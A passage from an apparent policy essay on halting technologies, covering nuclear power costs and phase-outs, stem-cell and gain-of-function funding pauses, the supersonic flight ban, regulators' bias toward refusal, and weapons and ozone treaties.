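| Doublings | Total output | Cost at 20% a doubling | Cost at 6% a doubling |
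|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 80% | 94% |
| 5 | 32 | 33% | 73% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11% | 54% |

Limiting deployment therefore also limits improvement. At the higher rate, if a government stops construction after five doublings, the technology remains about three times as expensive as it would have been after ten. Early restrictions slow improvement the most, because going from one plant to 32 takes as many doublings as going from 32 to 1,024.

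The curve shows a correlation, which doesn't prove that building more units lowers the cost. Materials may get cheaper for other reasons, or people may buy more because the price has already fallen. A country can also benefit from learning that happens elsewhere. If it stops making solar panels, it can later import better ones, but experience with reactors is harder to import because crews build most of a nuclear plant on site.

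Reactor costs stopped following such a curve around 1970. They then rose in the United States and, much more gradually, in France, according to Korzekwa's *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023).

### Why American reactors became so expensive

Korzekwa attributes a tenfold increase in American construction costs to safety oversight. That is nearly the whole increase Pielke reports, but there is good evidence that other causes contributed.

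The most detailed accounting comes from Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*. Across 107 American plants, they found that costs more than doubled with each doubling of cumulative capacity, a learning rate of −115 percent. They also looked for savings within particular designs, but in three of the four most common, the first plant was the cheapest. Rules were tightening while capacity grew, so the figure doesn't show that building reactors made them more expensive.

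Indirect costs such as engineering offices, supervisors and temporary buildings accounted for 72 percent of the increase in the cost of building nuclear plants between 1976 and 1987. Eash-Gates and colleagues also broke down the increase for the containment building, the airtight structure around the reactor, by cause. Safety inspectors and similar interference with work on site accounted for about 30 percent, and redesign for roughly another 30 percent. Most of the rest came from a fall in productivity that no regulation had directly required. In a survey at six plants, workers blamed missing tools and materials for 27 percent of their unproductive time.

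Regulation probably contributed to the redesigns and the low productivity as well, so 30 percent is closer to a minimum than a full estimate of its effect. The direct cost of the containment was only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost. Even so, Korzekwa's figure looks too high, because it leaves almost no role for bad management.

Some of the increase in nuclear plant costs came too early for the new rules to have caused it. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* describes a government report of March 1968 that put the previous year's rise at 15 to 20 percent. Part of this came from higher labour, material and interest costs, which were also making coal plants more expensive.

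*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), which covers 349 reactors in seven countries, found much milder cost increases outside the United States and falling costs in South Korea. One of the three argues in the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* that the steepest American increases were at plants under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident, about a third of the national fleet.

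*A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) argues that the original paper used selective data and "overnight" costs, which leave out interest. Interest matters because a company borrows for years before its plant earns anything. If the company spends evenly and pays 8 percent a year, interest adds about 22 percent to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build and about 64 percent to one that takes twelve. A regulator can therefore make a plant much more expensive just by delaying it.

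Counting interest raises the cost of nuclear power everywhere, but it also widens the cost gap between the United States and countries that built quickly. That gap is the best evidence that American conditions, including regulation, caused much of the high cost of nuclear power in the United States. But the evidence is limited because, as Eash-Gates and colleagues point out, hardly anyone has independently checked the figures for China, Japan and South Korea.

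### Leaving nuclear power and coming back

Italy and Germany both chose to give up nuclear power. Italians voted against it in November 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and their government had closed the last reactors by 1990. In June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident in Japan, Italians voted down a plan to build new ones. But Italy still uses nuclear power, because it imports about 15 percent of its electricity, much of it from France and Switzerland, which both have reactors.

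Germany passed a law in 2002 to phase out its nuclear reactors, extended their lives in 2010, and reversed the extension after the Fukushima accident. It closed eight reactors in 2011 and the last three in April 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha compared what German power stations did after 2011 with a model of what they would have done without the closures, and found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity. In a 2019 working paper, they estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year, mostly from some 1,100 additional deaths a year due to air pollution. In the version published in 2022, they lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. In both versions, the cost exceeded their estimate of the savings from fewer accidents and less nuclear waste.

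Those estimates depend on what replaced the reactors and on the price assigned to very rare accidents, which is difficult to set. The loss would have been much smaller if Germany had closed its coal plants first. The decision to phase out nuclear power held for more than a decade, through several coalitions and an energy crisis that delayed the final closures by only three and a half months.

Several governments have since moved back toward nuclear power. Belgium repealed its 2003 phase-out law in May 2025, and Italy's cabinet approved a bill that year to allow new reactors. Also in May 2025, President Trump ordered the American nuclear regulator to decide on new reactors within 18 months and set a goal of quadrupling the country's nuclear capacity by 2050. In early 2026 Japan restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, which had shut down after the Fukushima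 accident. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called his country's exit a serious strategic mistake in January 2026, but crews were already dismantling the reactors.

An industry takes much longer to recover from a ban than a parliament takes to repeal it. When American companies started building reactors again in 2013, few of their workers had ever built one. The owners of the Summer plant in South Carolina abandoned two reactors in 2017 after spending $9 billion. The two at Vogtle in Georgia started operating in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion. MacKenzie and Spinardi described the same loss of practical skill among bomb designers. This loss can prolong a halt even after everyone has stopped supporting it.

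### Stem cells and federal money

A government that wants to slow research can stop paying for it. Human embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, and researchers obtain them by destroying embryos a few days old. James Thomson's team at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for work on cell lines that already existed but refused it for new ones. States and private donors could still fund work on new lines. A laboratory that took both federal and other money had to keep its federally funded work physically separate from the rest.

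*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured the effect of the funding limit. It took 16 important stem-cell papers from a government report of June 2001 and counted how many later American and foreign papers cited them. The American share might have fallen even without the policy, because science was growing faster abroad. The study therefore made the same count for RNA interference, a way of switching off genes that also began with American discoveries in 1998 but faced no such limit. For example, if American stem-cell papers fell from 100 to 60 for every 100 foreign ones, while the ratio for RNA interference stayed the same, the estimated shortfall would be 40 percent.

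The shortfall was 35 to 40 percent over the whole period. It fell from about 59 percent in 2002–2003 to 29 percent in 2004–2007, and by 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant.

The recovery was uneven too. Researchers at the 25 leading American universities caught up almost completely, while those elsewhere did not. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001. State governments later contributed a lot of money, but the recovery had begun before New Jersey became the first to fund research projects in December 2005.

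*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) concluded instead that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. It counted 1,847 papers on the cells published up to 2010. American researchers had contributed to 34 percent of them, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Only 42 papers appeared in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, and most of the rest came after American research had started to recover, so a total for the decade does not show the early shortfall. Vakili and colleagues also accept that the policy reduced the creation of new cell lines, which was its target, though this work was less than a tenth of the field.

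They found larger effects on where people did the research. California alone accounted for 30 percent of American papers. Americans chose partners in countries with permissive rules 3.9 times as often as in countries with restrictive rules, compared with 1.5 times in the other fields. Officials and scientists in China, India and Brazil told another researcher that American reluctance had given them an opportunity.

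Legal restrictions on the research itself seem to have been far more effective than the American limit on funding. Countries with such restrictions, including Germany, Italy and Japan, produced 11 percent of the papers on embryonic stem cells but 25 percent of those on RNA interference. Permissive countries produced 54 percent of the stem cell papers and 37 percent of those on RNA interference. Public opinion may explain part of the difference, since a country that outlaws a kind of research probably has fewer scientists who want to do it.

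President Obama lifted the funding limit in March 2009. By then researchers had a partial substitute for embryonic stem cells. Shinya Yamanaka's team in Kyoto had made very similar cells from ordinary mouse cells in 2006, and his team and Thomson's did the same with human cells in 2007. The restrictions may have made the search for a substitute more attractive, but it had obvious scientific value without them.

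### Research on more dangerous viruses

Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new abilities, often to learn how it might cause a pandemic. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories, the White House paused federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The NIH stopped about 20 projects, then let several resume. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such proposals.

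The three-year funding pause delayed some experiments, but its reach depended largely on what counted as gain of function. In 2016 the NIH decided that the pause did not apply to work it was funding on hybrid bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. People still argue about whether that was right. The pause also did not legally bind anyone working without federal money.

President Trump's order of May 2025 went further. It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended it elsewhere until officials wrote a new policy. The order gave them 120 days, but the policy did not come until 2026. It also called for a plan to control research that the government does not fund, though such control would probably need a new law.

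Nobody can say how many lives either pause saved, because an epidemic that never starts leaves no evidence. Any harm the pauses did is almost as hard to measure, because nobody can tell whether a paused experiment would have improved a vaccine that people later needed.

### Supersonic flight

An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had military aircraft make 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months to test public reaction. The test turned many Americans against supersonic airliners, and in 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States. Concorde, the British and French airliner, flew passengers across the Atlantic from 1976 to 2003 and never had a successor, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after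 the Concorde* (2026).

The dates make it hard to blame the ban for the failure of supersonic airliners. Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concordes in January 1973, a few months before the ban took effect. The airlines knew a ban was likely, because the FAA had proposed one in 1970, but they also had to consider the price of the aircraft and the cost of its fuel. Ocean routes remained open after the ban, yet only British Airways and Air France, both state-owned at the time, ever bought Concordes.

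The Soviet Union provides a rough comparison, since it let its supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, fly over land. Aeroflot used it to carry passengers between Moscow and Alma-Ata for seven months in 1977 and 1978 and stopped after 55 flights. The Tu-144 was unreliable as well as expensive, so its failure doesn't prove that a better aircraft would have lost money. But poor economics would probably have defeated the supersonic airliners of the 1970s even without a ban.

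The ban probably mattered more for Concorde's potential successors. It prevented any successor from flying at supersonic speed on the busy routes across the United States, however quiet the aircraft, because it limited speed rather than noise. Manufacturers built only 20 Concordes, including prototypes, so cumulative production doubled little more than four times after the first aircraft. They never had the chance to learn what building hundreds might have taught them.

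The FAA's concern was the sonic boom, not speed itself. According to the agency's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), researchers in 1973 could not identify a level of boom that people would accept, and the agency thought later aircraft might keep the boom from reaching the ground. It allowed special test flights partly so that someone could show that an aircraft could do this.

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land within 180 days. The agency missed the deadline and published a proposal in July 2026. It would let an operator exceed the speed of sound after showing that the pressure from the aircraft's sonic boom would not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot at the surface. The public had until 17 August to comment. The House had already passed a bill to end the ban, and a Senate committee approved its own version in July, according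 to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. The FAA hopes to finish the new standards by mid-2027. An international standard is not expected until about 2031.

An aircraft can meet the limit by flying only slightly faster than sound at high altitude, because the warmer air below can then bend the boom back up before it reaches the ground. The American company Boom Supersonic has done this with a test aircraft. But the method doesn't work near Concorde's speed, which was twice the speed of sound. If airlines still don't want supersonic aircraft once they can fly them over land, that will be fairly good evidence that economics mattered more than the ban.

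### Why regulators tend to refuse

The FAA took 53 years to propose replacing a rule that it had always said might become unnecessary. Regulators rarely suffer for such delays. Korzekwa observes that people blame them for approving something that turns out badly, but give them little credit for approving something good and rarely hold them responsible for refusing it.

Suppose a new treatment will do either a certain amount of good or the same amount of harm, and the chance of harm is *p*. Someone who cared equally about both would approve it if *p* was below 50 percent. A regulator who gets all the blame for harm but only a tenth of the credit for good would approve it only if *p* was below (1 − *p*)/10, or about 9 percent. The regulator would therefore reject treatments with a chance of harm between 9 and 50 percent, even though they would do more good than harm on average.

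Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) became famous for refusing to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. President Kennedy gave her a well-deserved medal in 1962, but it is hard to think of an official who became a national hero for approving a good drug quickly.

There was the same caution in medical research about human challenge trials for Covid vaccines. In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give some volunteers the vaccine and others a placebo, then wait for people to catch the disease. Pfizer recruited about 44,000 people and had counted 170 cases when it announced its final results in November 2020. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect the volunteers, so they may need only about a hundred people and a few weeks.

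Tens of thousands of people offered to take part in such trials through a campaign group called 1Day Sooner. The first did not begin until March 2021, in Britain, after regulators had authorised several vaccines. Researchers gave the virus to 36 healthy young adults but did not test a vaccine. About half became infected, and none became seriously ill.

Korzekwa counts at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018, involving 25 diseases or other infections. But ethics committees have to approve such trials, and past abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left men with syphilis untreated, have made people wary. Doctors also had no reliable treatment in 2020 for volunteers who became very ill. Korzekwa thinks a company that infected volunteers without approval might have lost all standing in medicine and gone out of business.

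He also puts the economic cost of not running these trials at billions or trillions of dollars. That figure and his estimate of many thousands of lives lost both depend on the trials bringing vaccines forward by more than a month, which is uncertain. The British team needed months to prepare a suitable virus and find the right dose, and young volunteers could not have shown how well a vaccine protected the elderly. More than 90,000 Americans died of Covid in January 2021, but earlier approval would have saved only some of them, because manufacturers had few doses. Still, even a small fraction of the deaths in such a month is large compared with the risk to a hundred consenting adults.

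The incentive to refuse helps anyone who wants to halt a technology, because the developer has to prove its case each time it needs permission. It also means that a restriction can long outlast the reasons for it.

Regulators don't always lean this way. The FAA left much of the safety assessment of Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing itself, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A company with a lot to gain can press an agency steadily, while passengers don't know they are at risk. Patients can also apply pressure, as AIDS activists did in 1988 when they besieged the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. The agency sped up its reviews over the next few years. In December 2020 it authorised Pfizer's vaccine three weeks after the company applied, when more than 2,000 Americans were dying of Covid every day.

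## International treaties against weapons and pollutants

Italy could close its own nuclear reactors but not France's. Governments that want to stop something everywhere have to make a treaty. No police force will enforce it, so it lasts only while its members would rather keep it than break it.

A treaty is most likely to hold when its members agree exactly what they are banning, can see one another cheat, give up little by complying and face serious consequences for cheating. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) compares agreements going back to ancient bans on poison and finds that simple, complete bans usually worked best. Soldiers can understand a rule like "no gas" in the middle of a war. The early twentieth-century rules that allowed submarines and bombers but restricted their targets broke down in wartime.

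Detection and punishment can partly replace each other. Suppose a state would gain *G* by cheating in secret and lose *F* if the other members found out, and that they have a probability *π* of finding out. Cheating is a bad bet if

*πF* > (1 − *π*)*G*

which is the same as *π* > *G*/(*F* + *G*). If the penalty only equals the gain, the others need a better than even chance of catching the cheat. If the penalty is four times the gain, anything above 20 percent is enough. Inspectors with a 20 percent chance of finding a secret plant on each visit have a 67 percent chance of finding it within five visits. But they have to be visiting the right place, and somebody has to be willing to impose the penalty. Detection also matters to the honest members, who can afford to halt only if their rivals are unlikely enough to be cheating.

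### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States had been developing them since the Second World War, but Nixon's advisers doubted they were much use. Victims take days to fall ill, the wind can carry germs the wrong way, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Germs could also give poor countries a cheap way to kill huge numbers of people, so the United States had an interest in persuading everyone that biological weapons were not worth having.

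The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. It forbids members to develop, make or keep germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. This wording lets companies make vaccines, but a breach therefore often depends on what somebody intends to do with a microbe. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

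The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Biopreparat hid much of the work inside what looked like a civilian drug industry, and the programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and foreign scientists could not disprove this. The cause remained in dispute until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

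Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured the old American sites and found no weapons programme. Inspections in the 1970s might have removed that excuse, though Soviet leaders may have wanted the weapons whatever the Americans did.

Members negotiated over inspections until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspectors would miss cheats and could expose the secrets of drug companies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that verification has remained politically impossible because the work involves private companies as well as governments, research skills have spread around the world, and most biological research also has peaceful uses. No state has openly used biological weapons since 1972, but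 very few had done so before. The weapons' poor military value probably explains more of this restraint than the treaty does.

### Chemical weapons

Armies knew gas from the First World War, in which it killed about 90,000 people. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use in war but let countries make and store it. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the protocol would no longer bind them if an enemy broke it, so each could keep a stock as a deterrent.

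Restraint in the use of poison gas protected countries that could retaliate. The armies fighting one another in Europe in the Second World War had gas but did not use it in battle. But Italy gassed Ethiopians in the 1930s, Japan gassed Chinese troops, and Iraq gassed Iranian soldiers and Kurdish villagers in the 1980s. Scharre and Lamberth argue that fear of retaliation in kind restrains states at war far more than the law does.

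The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans making and keeping chemical weapons as well as using them. Members declare their stocks and destroy them in front of inspectors, who also visit civilian factories that handle certain chemicals. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. In July 2023 workers in Kentucky destroyed the last of these, the nerve agent sarin from stockpiled rockets. The United States finished 11 years late, partly because people living near the sites had objected to incinerators.

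Chemical weapons are easier to inspect for than biological ones. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent to affect a battle, and the factories that make it need recognisable ingredients. A biologist can grow a new stock of germs from one vial, so destroying a stockpile is weak evidence that a government has given up biological weapons.

Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and accepted inspections. In August 2013 its forces killed hundreds of people with sarin outside Damascus. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It then attacked with chlorine, which no treaty could take away because countries need it to purify water, and again with sarin. International investigators found the Syrian government responsible, but in 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of their work. The United States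 punished Syria with limited missile strikes in 2017 and 2018, and the convention's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent against a former spy in Salisbury in March 2018, less than six months after inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stocks.

Most armies have still done without chemical weapons, even though these have some value to them. Scharre and Lamberth point out that even the threat of gas forces an enemy to fight in masks, which make it harder to breathe, see and shoot. The chemical ban is therefore better evidence of deliberate restraint than the biological one, despite the violations.

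### The Baruch Plan

Governments first tried to control nuclear weapons with a much more ambitious plan. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first.

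BlueDot Impact's research compilation, *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, attributes the serious attention such plans received to the destruction of two cities and a sense of crisis in world politics. But these were not enough to produce an agreement. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports other scholars' explanations for the failure, including Cold War hostility, worries about sovereignty, American domestic politics and a Soviet belief that the plan would make American dominance permanent.

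The Soviet leaders had some reason for this belief. Even if the United States had destroyed its bombs, it would still have had people who knew how to build them, while Soviet physicists would have had to stop before they learned how. The Soviet Union continued its work and tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear nations. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, let the five countries that had tested a bomb by 1967 keep their weapons while they negotiated over disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Hatz cites an argument that the superpowers could agree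 to the treaty because by then each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to limit the number of nuclear states.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) counts nine nuclear states now, up from five when the treaty took effect in 1970. Israel probably had a bomb before then, so the real increase is slightly smaller. The paper also cites forecasts of 20 to 30 or more nuclear states by the 1980s. The abandoned programmes are better evidence of restraint than the shortfall from these forecasts, because those governments had taken at least some steps towards a bomb.

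Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons programme in the 1960s. In the 1970s, the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop theirs by threatening to withdraw support they relied on. American protection made it safer for them to go without a bomb, and the risk of losing it gave them a reason not to build one. South Africa had secretly built six bombs, which it dismantled around 1990 as the war in neighbouring Angola wound down and white rule approached its end. It then joined the NPT and admitted inspectors. The treaty gave countries like these a way to prove that they had stopped, but alliances and domestic politics were much of the reason they did. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

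Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency try to detect within about a month if somebody diverts 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb. They do not need to prevent the theft if they detect it early enough for other governments to respond. But until the 1990s they mainly checked the sites and materials that a country had declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Some of the secret work took place in undeclared buildings at a site the inspectors visited regularly, so more visits of the same kind would not have helped. Governments strengthened the system after discovering this.

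North Korea shows that detection may not stop a weapons programme. Inspectors found discrepancies in its plutonium records in 1992, but it announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty allows a member to leave with three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal as legitimate. North Korea has kept its bombs despite this and years of sanctions.

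### Nuclear tests and arsenals

A country that has never exploded a nuclear device is less sure that its design will work, so a ban on tests can slow development without restricting research. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them fairly easily, but they continued testing underground. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids every nuclear explosion. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported that 179 countries had ratified the treaty, but it is still not in force because nine states whose approval it requires have not ratified it.

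Most governments have behaved as though the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty were already in force. Countries set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before the treaty, and only North Korea has openly tested since 1998. About 300 stations monitor for explosions and sample the air. But the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) warns that very small tests could escape detection or be mistaken for earthquakes or non-nuclear explosions, and nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force.

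The United States has accused China of a small nuclear test in June 2020, but the available seismic data are inconclusive. President Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis". Russia's representative in Vienna said in November that Moscow was keeping its moratorium but would respond if the United States tested (Vedomosti, 2026). If each country holds back only while the others do, an ambiguous tremor could end thirty years of restraint even if no country had tested.

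The largest nuclear arsenals no longer have a legal limit. New START, which allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026, leaving both countries without limits for the first time in decades (Sobhan 2026, *New START*). The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that Russia had offered to keep to the main limits for another year, without verification.

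Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea, but later rejected it and asked for a new treaty that included China. China refused because its arsenal is much smaller, according to TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired*. Russia said it would observe the old limits as long as the United States did. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* cited reports of talks on a successor treaty, but said both countries seemed ready to deploy more weapons.

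The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000. Treaties helped by letting each side verify the other's cuts, but the end of the Cold War was probably the larger cause. Scharre and Lamberth think such complicated agreements were possible partly because they needed only two parties. A third party would make a successor treaty harder to negotiate.

### Ozone-destroying chemicals

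Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. It originally required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. As evidence of the damage grew and substitutes improved, the members agreed to phase out CFCs almost completely by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones.

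Complying with the Montreal Protocol on CFCs turned out to be cheap. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the biggest, DuPont, could expect to sell the replacements. Rich countries paid into a fund to help poorer ones convert their factories. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, so a country that stayed out could lose its suppliers and customers. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

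Giving up CFCs did not weaken a country against its rivals, as disarming alone could weaken a nuclear power, and every tonne a country cut reduced the damage even if others kept emitting. In the economist Scott Barrett's comparison, based on American government estimates from 1988, cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring Americans benefits of about $1.4 trillion if the country acted alone, or $3.6 trillion if others took part. Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer deaths over more than a century, so the totals are uncertain, but the benefit would exceed the cost even if it were a small fraction of the estimate.

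Atmospheric measurements also revealed cheating that official reports had missed, although this took several years. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, while countries were reporting almost no production. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency found Chinese foam manufacturers using it illegally. In 2019, researchers using measurements from South Korea and Japan traced roughly half of the increase, and possibly more, to eastern China. The Chinese authorities carried out inspections and closed illegal plants, and global emissions fell sharply.

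The article *Lessons for COP30* says countries have phased out 98 percent of ozone-destroying substances. CFCs remain in the air for decades, so the ozone layer recovers slowly. According to a UN-backed assessment released in 2023, it was expected to return to its 1980 condition around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. HFCs, one group of substitutes, do not harm ozone but strongly warm the climate, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce them too.

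### Anti-personnel landmines

Campaigners against landmines faced a weapon that almost any country could make and UN talks in which a single government could block an agreement. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to bypass those talks and sign a complete ban in December 1997. 122 countries did so, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten.

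Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million antipersonnel mines, and 32 members have cleared every known minefield on their territory. The United States, China and Russia never joined, but even countries outside the treaty mostly avoided using mines for years. Members kept the ban without regular inspections or automatic penalties. Many had little use for mines, and the campaign for a ban had made it embarrassing to use a weapon that kills farmers and children after a war ends.

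Countries near Russia began to reconsider the landmine ban after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Russia's large-scale use of mines helped stop Ukraine's 2023 offensive. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced in 2025 that they would leave the treaty, and the last withdrawal took effect in February 2026. Finland had destroyed about a million mines to comply with the treaty. It now plans to make a million new ones, according to *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026).

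The treaty does not let a country complete its withdrawal while at war, so Ukraine said it was suspending the treaty instead. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) called this unlawful. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reported that Ukraine had also been using mines.

The treaty still has 162 members, including Norway, which stayed despite its border with Russia. Fear of Russia does not decide the matter by itself, because governments also differ in how much they think mines would add to their defences. But the withdrawals suggest that a ban can last a generation with little enforcement and still lose the countries that feel most threatened. The right to leave makes governments more willing to sign, and they are most likely to use it when the weapon looks valuable again. Finke studied withdrawal clauses with an AI treaty in mind and found that the arms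 and environmental treaties he examined mostly set out how one member can leave and did not define conditions for ending the whole agreement.

### Comparing the treaties

| Target | Military or economic value | Visibility of cheating | Substitutes | Possible producers | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Low for most armies | Very low | Other weapons | Many | Huge Soviet breach, no open use by states |
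| Chemical weapons | Moderate | High for large stocks, low for small ones | Other weapons | Many | Declared stocks destroyed, some use since |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Fairly high at declared sites | An ally's protection, for some | Few, because bomb material is hard to make | Nine nuclear states, no limits on the largest arsenals |
| Nuclear tests | High for a new nuclear state | High, except for very small tests | Computer models and old test data | Nuclear states | Widely observed, treaty not in force |
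| CFCs | High at first | High, through air samples | Good and affordable | A few large companies | Almost complete phase-out |
| Landmines | Moderate, higher on a threatened border | Low for stocks, higher after use | Partial | Many | 162 members, five withdrawals |

Treaties have succeeded most clearly when the banned technology had little value or a good substitute. It helps if violations are easy to detect, but the mine ban held for years with little checking, while investigators identified Syria's violations of the chemical weapons ban without ending them. Having few producers made CFCs easier to phase out and nuclear weapons harder for new countries to build, but it has not led the existing nuclear states to disarm.

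Six cases are too few to show how much each feature matters, especially since several features tend to occur together. A good substitute, for example, makes compliance easier and reduces the reward for cheating. Governments are also more likely to sign treaties they expect to comply with easily, so some successful bans may have changed little.

A much larger review, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022), examined 224 studies and found consistent success only in trade and finance. A summary by the same researchers, Global Strategy Lab's *Most existing international treaties do not work*, lists security and the environment among the areas without measurable progress. These findings are averages over very different treaties, and researchers can hardly estimate how many weapons would have been built without them, so the review does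 not negate the Montreal Protocol's success. The review also found that enforcement was the only design choice that might make treaties more effective, which is consistent with the role of trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol.

Most of these treaties limit what governments and companies may make, keep or use, but do not restrict knowledge. The NPT protects members' right to peaceful nuclear research, and the Biological Weapons Convention lets scientists study dangerous microbes. Chemists still know how to make sarin and CFCs. Inspectors can count warheads and weigh chemicals and plutonium, but they cannot measure what people know in the same way. Even the Montreal Protocol does not set a precedent for the limits on knowledge that Bill Joy wanted.

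## Whether bans only postpone

Anyone who knows how to make a banned chemical can start making it again. Some writers have concluded that a ban can postpone a technology but never stop it. Others call this too pessimistic and cite cases of restraint. The two sides often have different lengths of time in mind, and each has chosen cases that favour its conclusion.

### The technological completion conjecture

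Nick Bostrom gave the boldest version of the first view in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His technological completion conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

A capability is something people become able to do, such as destroying a city with one bomb, and several technologies may provide it. The conjecture therefore does not predict that anyone will build a particular machine, and it sets no date. Bostrom points out that people may obtain a capability and never use it, so a permanent ban on deploying a technology is compatible with the conjecture. A permanent ban on developing one would contradict it only if people had no other way to get the same capability.

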